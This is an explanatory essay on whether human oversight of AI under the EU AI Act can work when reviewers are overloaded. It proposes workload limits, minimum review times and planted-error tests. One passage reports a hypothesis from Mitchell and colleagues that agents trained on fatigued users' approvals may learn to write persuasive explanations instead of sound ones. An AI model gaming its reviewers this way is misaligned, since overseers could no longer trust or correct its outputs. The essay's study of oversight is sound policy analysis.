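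Article 14 mentions automation bias, but requires only that overseers be able "to remain aware" of it. Awareness may not be enough, since flawed advice from ChatGPT misled physicians in Pakistan despite their training.

Neither article limits how many items an overseer handles or sets a minimum time for each. The Act does require two competent people to separately confirm a biometric identification, such as a face match, before anyone acts on it. *EU AI Act Human Oversight* calls this the only place where the Act prescribes a specific number of people, and notes exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

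A second reviewer helps less if both are rushed. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent. Both will then confirm 4% of false matches. If a heavier workload raises each reviewer's error rate to 40%, both will confirm 16%, so four times as many false matches get through even though the deployer still has two reviewers.

The Act's general wording could still limit workload. An overseer who makes 480 decisions a day may be unable to "duly monitor" the system, or may lack the support that Article 26 requires. A provider could also include a minimum review time in its instructions for use, which deployers must follow. But it has little reason to, because this would make its product look more expensive to use than a competitor's.

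Neither article applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The obligations for AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, are now due to apply from August 2, 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish compliance standards for providers. Those standards could include methods for estimating a safe workload, which may be easier to write than a single limit for every use.

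### Why appointing a reviewer is not enough

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' data protection authority, warns against assuming that a human reviewer makes a system safe. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions. A reviewer may lack the time to intervene, the knowledge to question a recommendation or the authority to reject it. Some reviewers also fear the consequences of overruling a system that turns out to be right.

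One of its examples is the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used to standardize grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, and having more time would not have changed that.

In another example, police in Durham, England, used a tool to assess the risk that suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decisions but often followed the tool's recommendations. This is weaker evidence that review was nominal, because the recommendations may have been good.

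The EDPS paper suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously and apply effective oversight. An employer whose staff approved each item within seconds would then plan for the AI's errors as though nobody had checked its output. The paper does not offer a legal interpretation, so this is design advice and does not create a new duty.

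Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight can also weaken the skills it requires. A programmer who mostly approves an agent's changes practises coding less and knows the project less well, and so finds it harder to spot a bad change. Agents also produce plans, actions and intermediate results faster than people can meaningfully review them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that governance rules describe what overseers must be able to do but offer little on whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

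They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve any explanation that reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write smooth explanations instead of sound ones. The overseer's fatigue would then make later outputs harder to check.

Their argument about volume is stronger than their claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of their evidence for the second concerns people who use AI for tasks such as writing essays, and they don't test whether reviewing an agent's work has the same effect. The feedback loop is also a hypothesis. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, but reply that a search engine returns something to read, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and that AI may change too quickly for people to catch up.

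### The case for flexible rules

No single number of items per hour would suit every overseer. A nurse can judge some alarms within seconds, but a doctor may need an hour to review a cancer treatment plan. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* criticizes Article 14 but accepts that a law covering so many fields has to be open to interpretation. A hospital knows how experienced its staff are and how difficult their cases tend to be, which a legislator can't know in advance.

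The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that fixed categories may also lead manufacturers to design products around the boundaries between categories instead of the actual risk. The artificial choices that developers complained about are an example. The Chamber wants requirements to increase gradually with risk, and wants FDA to consider whether a human reviewer is present, how qualified that person is and how urgent the decision is. The reviewer's caseload would be a sensible addition to that list.

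Leaving workload to the employer is a problem because the employer benefits from faster review. If a hospital doubles the number of cases each doctor checks, it saves on salaries, while patients bear much of the harm from missed errors and the doctor may take the blame. The hospital's managers may also know less than its doctors about how long a proper check takes. A flexible rule could address this by requiring each employer to set a workload limit, test whether reviewers still catch errors at that limit, and record when they exceed it.

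### What a workload requirement could specify

A rule of this kind already exists for people who examine cell samples for cancer. Under the US Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), they may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and examining that many must take at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Employers may not use the maximum as a target. A supervisor also sets a limit for each screener based on their performance and reassesses it at least every six months.

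A workload requirement for AI oversight could take several forms, each of which an employer could satisfy without improving review.

| Requirement | How it could fail | Similar practice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum items per hour | The employer combines many decisions into one item | CLIA's limit on slides |
| Minimum time per item | The reviewer leaves an item open without reading it | CLIA's eight-hour rule, which sets only an average |
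| Detection of planted errors | The employer plants errors that are easy to spot | Test images in airport baggage screening |
| Authority to refuse more work | The employer penalizes people who use it | curl's limit on open code changes |

A limit on how many items an overseer reviews depends on what counts as an item. A coding agent's plan could count as one item, or each command in it could count separately. Ten diagnoses for one patient could count as one item or ten. Counting the separate checks each item requires would avoid this problem, though someone would have to estimate that number.

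A minimum time per item prevents instant approvals but doesn't ensure that reviewers pay attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether review times fail to rise as the work becomes more complex. Either pattern could mean that reviewers are paying less attention, or that experience has made them faster. They acknowledge that this tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to evaluate staff.

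They also recommend breaks and rotation between tasks. Similarly, European aviation security rules normally limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray review. Shorter sessions may help with fatigue, but they don't reduce the number of bags each screener must check unless the airport adds screeners or accepts longer queues.

Planted errors measure detection more directly. Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice them, and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands worked the same way. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The system would have to keep planted errors from taking effect even if the reviewer approved them.

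The number of planted errors matters too. Suppose a reviewer must catch at least 17 out of 20 to continue at the same pace. Someone who catches 90% of errors on average would fail about 13% of the time, and someone who catches 70% would pass about 11% of the time. If one item in 50 contains a planted error, the test requires 1,000 items. A reviewer who handles 480 items a day would finish in just over two days, but one who handles 48 would need about 21. The method therefore suits fast queues better than slow, complex reviews. For those, a second expert could recheck a sample of decisions.

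The authority Article 26 requires also differs from the authority to refuse more work. An overseer may be free to reject every recommendation but still have to decide on 480 of them that day. Some organizations limit or negotiate volume, as curl does with code changes and Anthropic has promised to do with its reports of software flaws.

A right to refuse reviews is effective only if unreviewed items do not go ahead automatically. If a system acts unless someone objects within a few minutes, refusing to review an item has the same effect as approving it. The employer would also have to stop rewarding overseers for the number of items they clear, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. An overseer who loses a bonus by refusing work has a strong reason to take on the work and check less.
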